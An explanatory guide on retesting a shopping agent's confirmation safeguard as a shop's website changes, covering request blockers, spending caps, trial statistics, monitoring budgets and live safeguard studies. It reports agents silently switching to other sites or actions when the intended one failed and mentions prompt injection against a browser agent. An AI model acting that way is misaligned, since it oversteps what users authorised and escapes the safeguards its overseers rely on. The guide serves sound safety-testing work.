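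None of these figures measures a safeguard. Zhang and colleagues told every agent that the user had authorised all its actions and that it shouldn't ask for confirmation. A run generally fails if the agent stops before the final action, and six of the eight models often stopped just before it. Stopping there may be correct for an agent that is supposed to ask before buying.

To use the method for her own test, the developer should remove that instruction and place the blocker after the safeguard. If the safeguard asks first, it has caught the purchase. If a purchase request reaches the blocker before the safeguard has asked, the safeguard has missed it, but the blocker still prevents the charge.

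### What a blocked request can't reveal

The server never receives a blocked request, so the test can't show how the server would have responded. Larkfield might have rejected the address, asked for another confirmation or charged a different price.

The worst case for this method is a changed default that makes calls that used to create draft orders place real ones. If the blocker stops these calls, the developer never learns that they now make purchases, and if it lets them through as harmless, the shop charges the card.

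Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that they couldn't make safe by blocking one request, such as uncontrolled changes to account settings, chains of irreversible steps, and real payments and subscriptions with no safe point for blocking. Their results therefore provide the least evidence about the workflows where safeguards are most important.

Counting blocked requests doesn't show how many purchases an agent would have completed, either. The success rates imply 215 successful runs out of 1,224, but the software blocked a request in only 111. At least 104 runs therefore succeeded with nothing blocked. The scoring rules allow for some of these, for example when a site requires a phone number that the test account doesn't have. But the same result could occur if the final request didn't match the pattern and reached the site. The published totals don't distinguish these cases, and a developer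 running such a test should distinguish them for every run.

### When the blocker goes out of date

The pattern depends on the service's interface, so drift can make it fail too. Suppose the developer's blocker stops `POST /v1/orders` and Larkfield moves orders to `POST /v2/checkout`. If her safeguard relies on the same outdated address, the agent will buy the kettle without asking or being blocked. She should therefore write the blocker's list of addresses separately from the safeguard's, and make it cover far more.

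Zhang and colleagues checked their patterns on the 153 human runs. The software blocked every final request reached in those runs and did not block any ordinary navigation. But the team had identified the final requests from these same runs, so the result shows only that the patterns worked at the time and on the routes people took.

One agent run set off the blocker too early. While Claude Sonnet 4.6 was typing a delivery address at the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, the page sent a preliminary request with the address, city and phone number still empty. The request matched the blocker's pattern, although the agent hadn't submitted an order. A blocked request ends a run, and this run ended after 173 seconds, in the middle of the address, so the false match may have cut it short. Zhang and colleagues instead present this as the agent failing to commit to the purchase.

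A strict pattern has the opposite problem, because it can let a purchase through. In another run, the agent's final request to the delivery service DoorDash lacked a required field, the cart's identifier, and the team concluded that no order had gone through. At Larkfield, a request without the `submit` field could still make a purchase, because the shop fills in that field itself. The blocker should therefore stop any request whose address and method could lead to a purchase, whatever fields it contains. The contents should be assessed during scoring.

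The team also audited 177,687 other requests that could have changed something on a server. They inspected by hand the 464 that contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment", and found none that completed an irreversible action. This check would have missed a purchase request with an uninformative name.

A safer design blocks every such request unless the developer has listed it as harmless. She can build the list from the requests recorded during a supervised run, and stop the test when a new one appears. She needs a list because sites also use `POST` requests to read data, so blocking all of them would break many pages. If a redesign introduces a new request that would charge her card, the test stops before sending it. The draft call remains a problem, since she would probably have listed it as harmless.

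### Limits outside the agent

Because the blocker can fail, the developer needs other limits that neither the agent nor a change at the shop can remove.

The first is a list of allowed destinations. Some agents silently switched sites when the intended one didn't work. They replaced Uber Eats with DoorDash or SkipTheDishes, and one turned a rental application on the property site Zillow into a contact message on another rental site. A pattern written for Zillow would not have matched that message. The developer should enforce the list at the network level so that it also covers scripts that send requests without the browser. Zhang and colleagues told agents not to use such scripts, but an agent can disobey an instruction.

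The second precaution is a spending cap. The test account should have one card, with a limit just above the price of the most expensive order in the plan, and no store credit or option to pay later. A cap doesn't stop the agent from sending a message, posting a review or placing an order that the shop invoices afterwards.

Third, the accounts should be disposable and contain no real customer's data, purchases or messages. Zhang and colleagues gave agents an invented person's details, a fake payment card and a new email address for each run. Using an invented identity can break a site's rules, so the developer should tell Larkfield that the accounts are for testing.

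A tester also needs a way to stop a run. Zhang and colleagues ended each run after 30 minutes, or after five minutes without an action. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash repeated an invalid command for more than 100 turns. If the command had been a valid click on "Buy now", the agent could have placed many orders before reaching the time limit. The software should end the run at the first unexpected order, freeze the card and log the account out. A person should watch live runs and be able to do the same by hand.

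### Permission, bot detection and other people

A site's terms of service may forbid automated visits, multiple accounts or orders that the customer doesn't intend to keep. The developer should read the terms and ask Larkfield for written permission that lists the accounts, the dates, the number of runs and what she will order and cancel. If Larkfield refuses, she can still use a replica. She can also use passive scoring if the shop permits the agent itself.

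Permission also solves the problem of bot detection, which blocked many of the agents. In a sample of 26 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight encountered it. Agents are easy to recognise by their typing. They left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with about 200 for people. *TimeWarp* predicts that bot detection will become stricter.

Ramesh and colleagues used a browser modified to avoid detection and software that solves CAPTCHAs automatically. Zhang and colleagues expected agents to attempt CAPTCHAs, although their ethics statement says the benchmark isn't meant for bypassing anti-bot systems or terms of service. Even apart from the rules, disguising the browser is a poor choice for a safeguard test, because the developer would be testing a browser that her customers don't use, and Larkfield might respond by blocking the agent for everyone. She can instead ask Larkfield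 to let the test accounts through, then check that they still get the same pages as customers.

Larkfield can't give permission on behalf of everyone a test affects. A test order may reserve the last kettle in stock, or someone may have to pack it. On a marketplace, an independent seller may bear the cost of a cancellation. A fake job application takes up an employer's time even if the applicant withdraws it the next day. The developer should order something plentiful that Larkfield itself sells, and should send test messages only to people who have agreed to receive them.

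Blocking the final request doesn't prevent all of these effects. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, about 101,000 of the other requests (57%) went to tracking and advertising companies, which may have counted the test visits as real. Other requests logged in or changed baskets. Zhang and colleagues advise against high volumes of automated traffic, which is a reason to do most testing on a replica.

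### A test plan for the shopping agent

Suppose Larkfield agrees to the test and offers a test mode. The developer opens two accounts, each with a card limited to £10. She chooses a £2 tea towel that customers can collect from a store, so there is no delivery charge. Before any agent runs, she buys one by hand, cancels the order and checks that she gets a refund.

| Stage | What she does | When she goes on |
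|---|---|---|
| Replica | Runs the 500 March cases and new ones for "Buy now" and `POST /v2/checkout`; carries out everything the safeguard allows | No order appears without a question |
| Test mode | Sends the three `submit` calls | The results match the March record, or she has updated the rules |
| Live, purchases blocked | Gives the agent 30 shopping tasks and 30 harmless ones, and declines every purchase | No miss and no unexplained request |
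| Live, real effects | Sends the three `submit` calls with one tea towel in the basket | Orders and charges match the record |

In the third stage, the blocker also stops draft calls, because the live shop may treat them differently from the test mode. The developer compares three sources for each shopping task:

| Safeguard | Blocker | Order list | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before the purchase | Blocks nothing | No order | The safeguard caught the purchase |
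| Doesn't ask | Blocks a purchase request | No order | A miss that cost nothing |
| Doesn't ask | Blocks a preliminary request | No order | A false match; repeat the run |
| Doesn't ask | Blocks nothing | New order | A miss, and the blocker is out of date |
| Asks | Blocks nothing | New order | Something bought the goods before the question, or despite a "no" |

After either of the last two results, she cancels the order and stops all live tests until she knows which request placed it. If the safeguard catches all 30 purchases, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 10% of similar ones, but only on the page variants her two accounts received.

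In the last stage, she sends the calls herself, without the agent, because she is testing the shop. She first sets `submit` to false, then leaves it out, and finally sets it to true. After each call she checks the order list and the card, cancels any order and empties the basket. If the first call places an order, she stops. Even if all three calls charge the card before she can cancel anything, she spends £6, and the cap would block the purchase of a kettle.

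The second call shows the new default, which none of the earlier stages could do reliably. The call should cost her £2 until the refund arrives. A £2 order may skip checks that Larkfield applies to larger ones, so she shouldn't assume a £400 order would go through the same way.

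## Judging whether retesting can keep up

With a test plan like that, the developer can find out whether her safeguard works at Larkfield today. But Larkfield may change again before she finishes repairing the rules, and she has other shops to test. Retesting keeps up if she responds soon enough after a harmful change to keep the expected harm below a limit she set in advance.

### A limit on the delay

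Suppose relevant changes arrive at a rate of λ per month, the safeguard stays broken for an average of *D* months after each one, and customers lose *r* pounds a month while it is broken. As long as *D* is much shorter than the time between changes,

expected loss per month ≈ λ × *D* × *r*

In the earlier example, a redesign let 60 purchases a month through without confirmation. If customers would have refused 3% of them (the share of prompts that Claude Code users decline) and each unwanted purchase costs £40, *r* is £72 a month. With λ = 0.1 and a limit of £1 a month, *D* can be at most 0.14 months, or about four days. If the average unwanted purchase cost £400, *D* could be at most about ten hours.

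Even with a four-day delay, each change has a 22% chance of causing at least one unwanted purchase. That may be acceptable for a kettle the customer can return, but even one rare miss is unacceptable if the agent can delete a company's database. Srivastava therefore requires a separate assessment of severe but plausible scenarios, even when the expected loss is low.

### Where the time goes

The delay is the time it takes to find the change, retest the safeguard and respond to the result. In the table, which uses illustrative times, the developer compares pages and schemas daily, makes the `submit` test calls monthly, and usually needs two days for a full retest and one for a repair.

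| Drift | Finding it | Retesting | Responding | Longest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New API version, announced a month ahead | Before it happens | 2 days | 1 day | Retesting, which can finish before the switch |
| "Buy now" button for all customers | Half a day | 2 days | 1 day | Retesting |
| Changed default, unpublished | 15 days | 2 days | 1 day | Finding it |
| New button for 5% of accounts | Possibly never, with ten test accounts | 2 days | 1 day | Finding it |
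| Free trial that the policy doesn't cover | Half a day | 2 days | Weeks | Responding, because someone has to decide what counts as spending |

If the software suspends purchases as soon as an alert arrives, customers are exposed to the "Buy now" button for half a day instead of three and a half. The retest and repair still take three days, during which customers can't use the agent but don't lose money. Preventing more harm then depends on faster detection, since faster retests mainly restore the service sooner.

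### How many clean trials a claim needs

The bound used for the March record puts the miss rate below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence when *n* independent trials produce no misses. Srivastava calculates that showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a miss, and showing one below 0.1% takes 2,995. A single miss raises the requirement for 1% to 473 trials. The developer has to choose the threshold and the number of trials before she starts, because the bound no longer holds if she keeps adding trials until the result looks good.

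Her evidence can also go out of date while she collects it. At two trials a day, 299 trials take five months. If the shop makes an average of 0.1 relevant changes a month, there is a 39% chance that it makes at least one in that time, in which case the trials before and after the change test different versions of the shop. Running enough trials to support a rate below 0.1% would take four years.

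Pooling trials from 50 services makes it much faster to reach 299, because each service needs only about six. The pooled result supports a claim about the average miss rate but not about each service, because a service that lets 30% of purchases through still has a 12% chance of passing its six trials. Even with 299 trials at every service, two or three of the 50 safeguards would probably pass if they all had a true miss rate of exactly 1%.

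### A budget for 50 services

Suppose each trial costs £0.10 in computing and each hour of staff time costs £40. A full retest includes 299 purchases, about 200 harmless actions and the test calls that check for silent changes. It also takes two hours of staff time, which brings the cost to £130. Each service averages 0.08 visible relevant changes and 0.02 unpublished changes to its defaults a month, so the developer faces about five relevant changes a month across all services.

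She could pay for these activities:

- **Full retests:** all 50 services, once a month.
- **Tests triggered by change:** five automatic checks per service per day at £0.01 each, and a full retest after each relevant change they find. As in the earlier example, 1% of checks raise a needless alert, and each alert takes 20 minutes to review.
- **A daily sample:** two purchase trials per service per day, with the final request blocked. In 1% of them, something unrelated goes wrong and takes 20 minutes to investigate.
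- **Test calls:** one set per service per month, with a small real order that takes 15 minutes to place, check and cancel.

| Activity | Cost per month | Delay in finding a visible change that lets 30% of purchases through | The same, for 1% of purchases | Delay in finding an unpublished default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retests | £6,500 | 15 days | 17 days | 15 days |
| Tests triggered by change | £1,650 | Half a day | Half a day | Not found |
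| Daily sample | £700 | 1.5 days | 50 days | Not found |
| Test calls | £500 | Not found | Not found | 15 days |

The last three together cost £2,850, less than half as much as the monthly full retests, and detect visible changes much sooner. Most of the cost of the triggered tests is staff time spent on needless alerts, so better filtering would save more than cheaper computing. The daily sample is worth adding because the agent may find a way to buy that the page comparisons don't cover.

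If an alert suspends purchases at once, visible changes now cost customers about £0.10 per service per month, within the £1 limit. Suppose the changed default turns 20 drafts a month into unwanted £40 orders. Monthly test calls would then leave an expected loss of £8 per service per month. To meet the limit, she would have to repeat the calls every three or four days, at a cost of about £4,400 a month. Setting `submit` to false in every draft call avoids the same loss at almost no cost, provided the shop honours the field.

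Retesting isn't always worth its price. In a first year without any retests, the visible changes would cost customers an average of about £26 per service per month, but the triggered tests cost £33. With twice as many purchases, the tests would pay for themselves. A developer with little traffic may do better by having the agent ask before every purchase.

### Four activities with different purposes

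Srivastava separates four activities that people often call continuous evaluation:

| Activity | When | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When evidence or permission to operate reaches its end date | Whether both are still current |
| Continuous monitoring | From constantly to monthly, depending on the risk | Whether a signal has crossed a preset threshold |
| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly, depending on the risk | Whether safeguards and monitors work when something really fails |
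| Event-triggered reassessment | After a change, an incident or a near miss | Whether particular evidence still holds |

Monitoring doesn't show that a safeguard works. If a month of page comparisons raises no alerts, Larkfield may have changed nothing, or the comparison software may have stopped running. To find out, the developer can add a fake "Buy now" button to a test page and see whether the alert arrives and someone suspends purchases. Ten successes in ten such drills are modest evidence, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 69%.

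For the highest-risk cases, Srivastava suggests daily checks of signals, weekly human reviews, monthly safeguard retests and permission to operate for at most 90 days. These intervals are illustrative defaults with no data behind them. For audits of AI companies, Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend deep reviews once or twice a year for slow-moving matters such as governance, and automated monitoring for API behaviour. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) adds that evidence often loses its value abruptly, which favours tests triggered by events over tests on a fixed schedule.

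### Certifying software that changes every week

Security certification has faced this problem for longer. Under Common Criteria, an international standard, accredited laboratories evaluate products such as firewalls and routers, and more than thirty countries recognise the certificates. *Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* (Patel, 2026) describes evaluations that take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Each certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration.

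When the manufacturer releases a security patch, the customer must either install it and leave the certified version or keep running software with a known weakness. Certificates can be extended to minor updates, but the extensions arrive more slowly than the patches. If a manufacturer releases a new version every week and the evaluation takes six months, the certified version is about 26 releases behind when the certificate arrives. Certifying a cloud service is even harder because the customer has no fixed version to install.

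Patel discusses two possible solutions. A laboratory could certify the process that produces new versions and spot-check some of them, or certify a small, stable core and accept that the rest keeps changing. Either would make a certificate mean less than it does now, and Patel knows of no workable version of either. The study draws on public records and one evaluator's experience from 2019 to 2021, so it explains how certificates become outdated but doesn't measure how often they do.

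The developer is worse off than a firewall's owner in one respect, because her customers can't keep using Larkfield's March website. She also can't certify Larkfield's release process. But she can apply the idea of a stable core by putting the most important check where the card is charged and testing it more thoroughly than the rules about pages. Patel also recommends a command that reports whether a product is still in its certified configuration. The agent's software could similarly compare the current page and schema with the record before each purchase.

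Mirto and colleagues cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance on predetermined change control for AI-enabled medical devices. Such planning suits a manufacturer that controls its own updates, so it would help with changes to the developer's safeguard but not with changes Larkfield makes.

### Repeated tests of live safeguards

The most detailed published example of repeated safeguard testing on live services predates AI agents. Web browsers use blacklists to warn people before they open a phishing site, which imitates a real company to steal passwords or payment details. For *PhishTime* (2020), Oest, Safaei and colleagues created 2,862 harmless imitations of PayPal's site, with the company's permission. They reported the sites to the blacklists in six rounds over nine months, about one round every six weeks, and measured how long the warnings took to appear.

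Simple sites appeared on a blacklist after as little as 55 minutes on average. Common tricks for avoiding detection, such as sending visitors through a shortened link, raised the average to as much as 2 hours and 58 minutes and made detection up to 19% less likely. Some sites that used more advanced scripts never appeared on a blacklist.

Repeating the tests also revealed safeguards that had got worse. The blacklists caught fewer sites, apparently because PayPal's own detection system had failed, and PayPal fixed it after hearing of the result. The link-shortening service Bitly had become worse at blocking malicious links, but the company didn't reply to the team. A single test would have missed both declines, and the Bitly case shows that a tester who finds a problem may be unable to get it fixed. With six weeks between rounds, a safeguard could also have been failing for more than a month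 before the next test.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent account, from Uber, of a guardrail that checks customers' requests and the agent's replies. A new version must pass tests on clear examples, attacks and samples of real traffic. It then runs silently on live traffic beside the old version, and blocks real requests for a limited group before full release. If it does worse, Uber restores the old version. The guardrail doesn't inspect the agent's intermediate actions, so this process wouldn't reveal whether a click on "Buy now" went through unconfirmed.

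Pal and colleagues also warn against treating the share of blocked requests as an error rate. If the number of questions from the shopping agent's safeguard suddenly halves, the developer has a reason to investigate, but she needs cases with known answers to tell whether misses have increased.

OpenAI tests its browser agent Atlas with automated attacks. After these attacks uncovered a new kind of prompt injection (malicious instructions to the agent in a page's text), the company retrained the model and strengthened its other safeguards. Such testing finds weaknesses that attackers could exploit, whereas changes to an honest shop's website can make a safeguard miss something it should catch, with no attacker involved.

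### What frequent tests can and can't settle

Some automated checks are cheap enough to run almost as often as the developer likes. For example, she can detect when a provider replaces the language model behind her safeguard. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single word or part of a word from a model and tracks the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. Over more than four months, the method found 37 suspected changes across 189 models served by ten providers.

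*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that hourly checks cost an average of $0.52 a year per model, so checking 50 models would cost $26 a year. It also reports lasting changes at 8 of 53 addresses. One of these matched a public changelog entry saying that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. With these checks, the developer would learn within hours that the model had probably changed, but she would still need a retest to learn whether recall had fallen.

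*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends replaying past incidents, attacks and unusual cases after every change to the model, its memory policy or the software around its tools. Automation suits this because the changes happen on the developer's side and she knows when to start the replay. But when Larkfield changes the meaning of a call without changing its schema, nothing triggers the replay.

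More trials also don't help if they run in the wrong setting. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) ranks test settings from saved data, through replays and sandboxes, to silent runs on live events and finally limited real actions. It argues that a claim should never go beyond the highest level tested. A million trials without a miss on a copy of the shop as it was in March would support a very low miss rate for that copy, but they would give no information about a default that changed in October.

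The same budget can't cover rare cases or page variants that the test accounts never get. Frequent testing is therefore most convincing for visible changes that affect many customers. For other changes, she gets more protection from limiting what the agent can do while she doesn't know whether the safeguards still work.

### Between the change and the retest

When an alert arrives, the developer can choose from several temporary restrictions:

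| Restriction | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the tool | Stops all purchases at the shop while the agent can still search | The agent reaches the shop by another route, or a permitted call now buys something |
| Ask before every action that could buy | Lets customers keep buying | Customers stop reading the questions |
| Cap the amount | Limits the loss from each purchase | Many small purchases add up, unless there is also a daily cap |
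| Hold the action | Gives the customer time to cancel | The customer doesn't notice, or the shop changes during the wait |

Srivastava's model helps explain why holding orders can be worth the inconvenience. The share of failures contained is *d* × *t* × *c*, where *d* is the chance of detecting a failure, *t* is the chance of acting in time after detecting it, and *c* is the chance that the action then contains it. If the shop charges the card immediately, *t* is zero, and even perfect detection doesn't prevent the first customer's unwanted purchase. Suppose the agent's software instead holds each order for a day before sending it. If customers notice 80% of the unwanted orders, cancel 75% of those in time, and every cancellation works, the hold prevents 60% of the unwanted purchases.

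The software has to hold the request before Larkfield receives it. It should also check the page and schema again before sending.

Reducing the number of customers who can use the agent is a weaker measure. Srivastava points out that running a system for only 5% of cases limits the scale of the harm but leaves its cause in place. A restriction meant to address a serious risk should include a control outside the model that blocks the route to harm, and evidence that the control works. Fortune (October 2025) describes two possible patterns in OpenAI's Atlas. In logged-out mode, the agent works without the user's account credentials, so it couldn't use a card saved in a shop account. Watch Mode helps users stay aware and in control while the agent is on sensitive sites.

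Each restriction needs an owner and a retest deadline. Under Srivastava's rules, a result that needs retesting can support existing uses until that deadline, but it can't justify giving the agent new powers. If the deadline passes without a retest, the developer should suspend purchases.

### Accepting, limiting or withdrawing an old result

The developer can decide what to do with an old result by answering the questions below. The strictest answer in any row determines the outcome.

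| Question | Accept | Limit | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the safeguard's assumptions still hold? | Yes, all of them | One fails, but only on a route that the agent can no longer use | One fails on an open route |
| Have critical entries in the record changed? | No, or she can show that the difference is harmless | One is unknown, and a tested restriction covers it | One has changed without explanation, or there is no record |
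| Do the trials support the stated miss rate? | Yes | They support only a higher rate | Later results contradict it |
| Do the tests cover the current customers? | Yes | They omit some regions or variants | They come only from a copy that no longer matches the shop |
| Is the expected loss below the limit? | Yes | Only with a restriction | No, even with a restriction |
| Is the result still in date? | Yes | It is past its review date, but not its retest deadline | It has expired |

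To limit a result, she states exactly which routes, customers and dates it still covers, and keeps the agent within them.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update calls into question only the conclusions whose subject, conditions or assumptions it changes. Evaluators who withdraw a result can often keep using the task definitions, the scoring method and the evidence about unchanged parts. Without current evidence, the broader claim is no longer supported, but the safeguard may still be reliable.

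The developer should withdraw the March claim of 100% recall because "Buy now" is an open route on which an assumption fails. She can keep a limited version of the claim if her software blocks the product-page buttons, `POST /v2/checkout` and `place_at`, and always sends `submit` as false. That version would cover only the remaining routes, for UK customers with English pages and a saved card, and would expire on 3 December. Either way, she has to withdraw the 1% false-alarm rate because the basket page was renamed.
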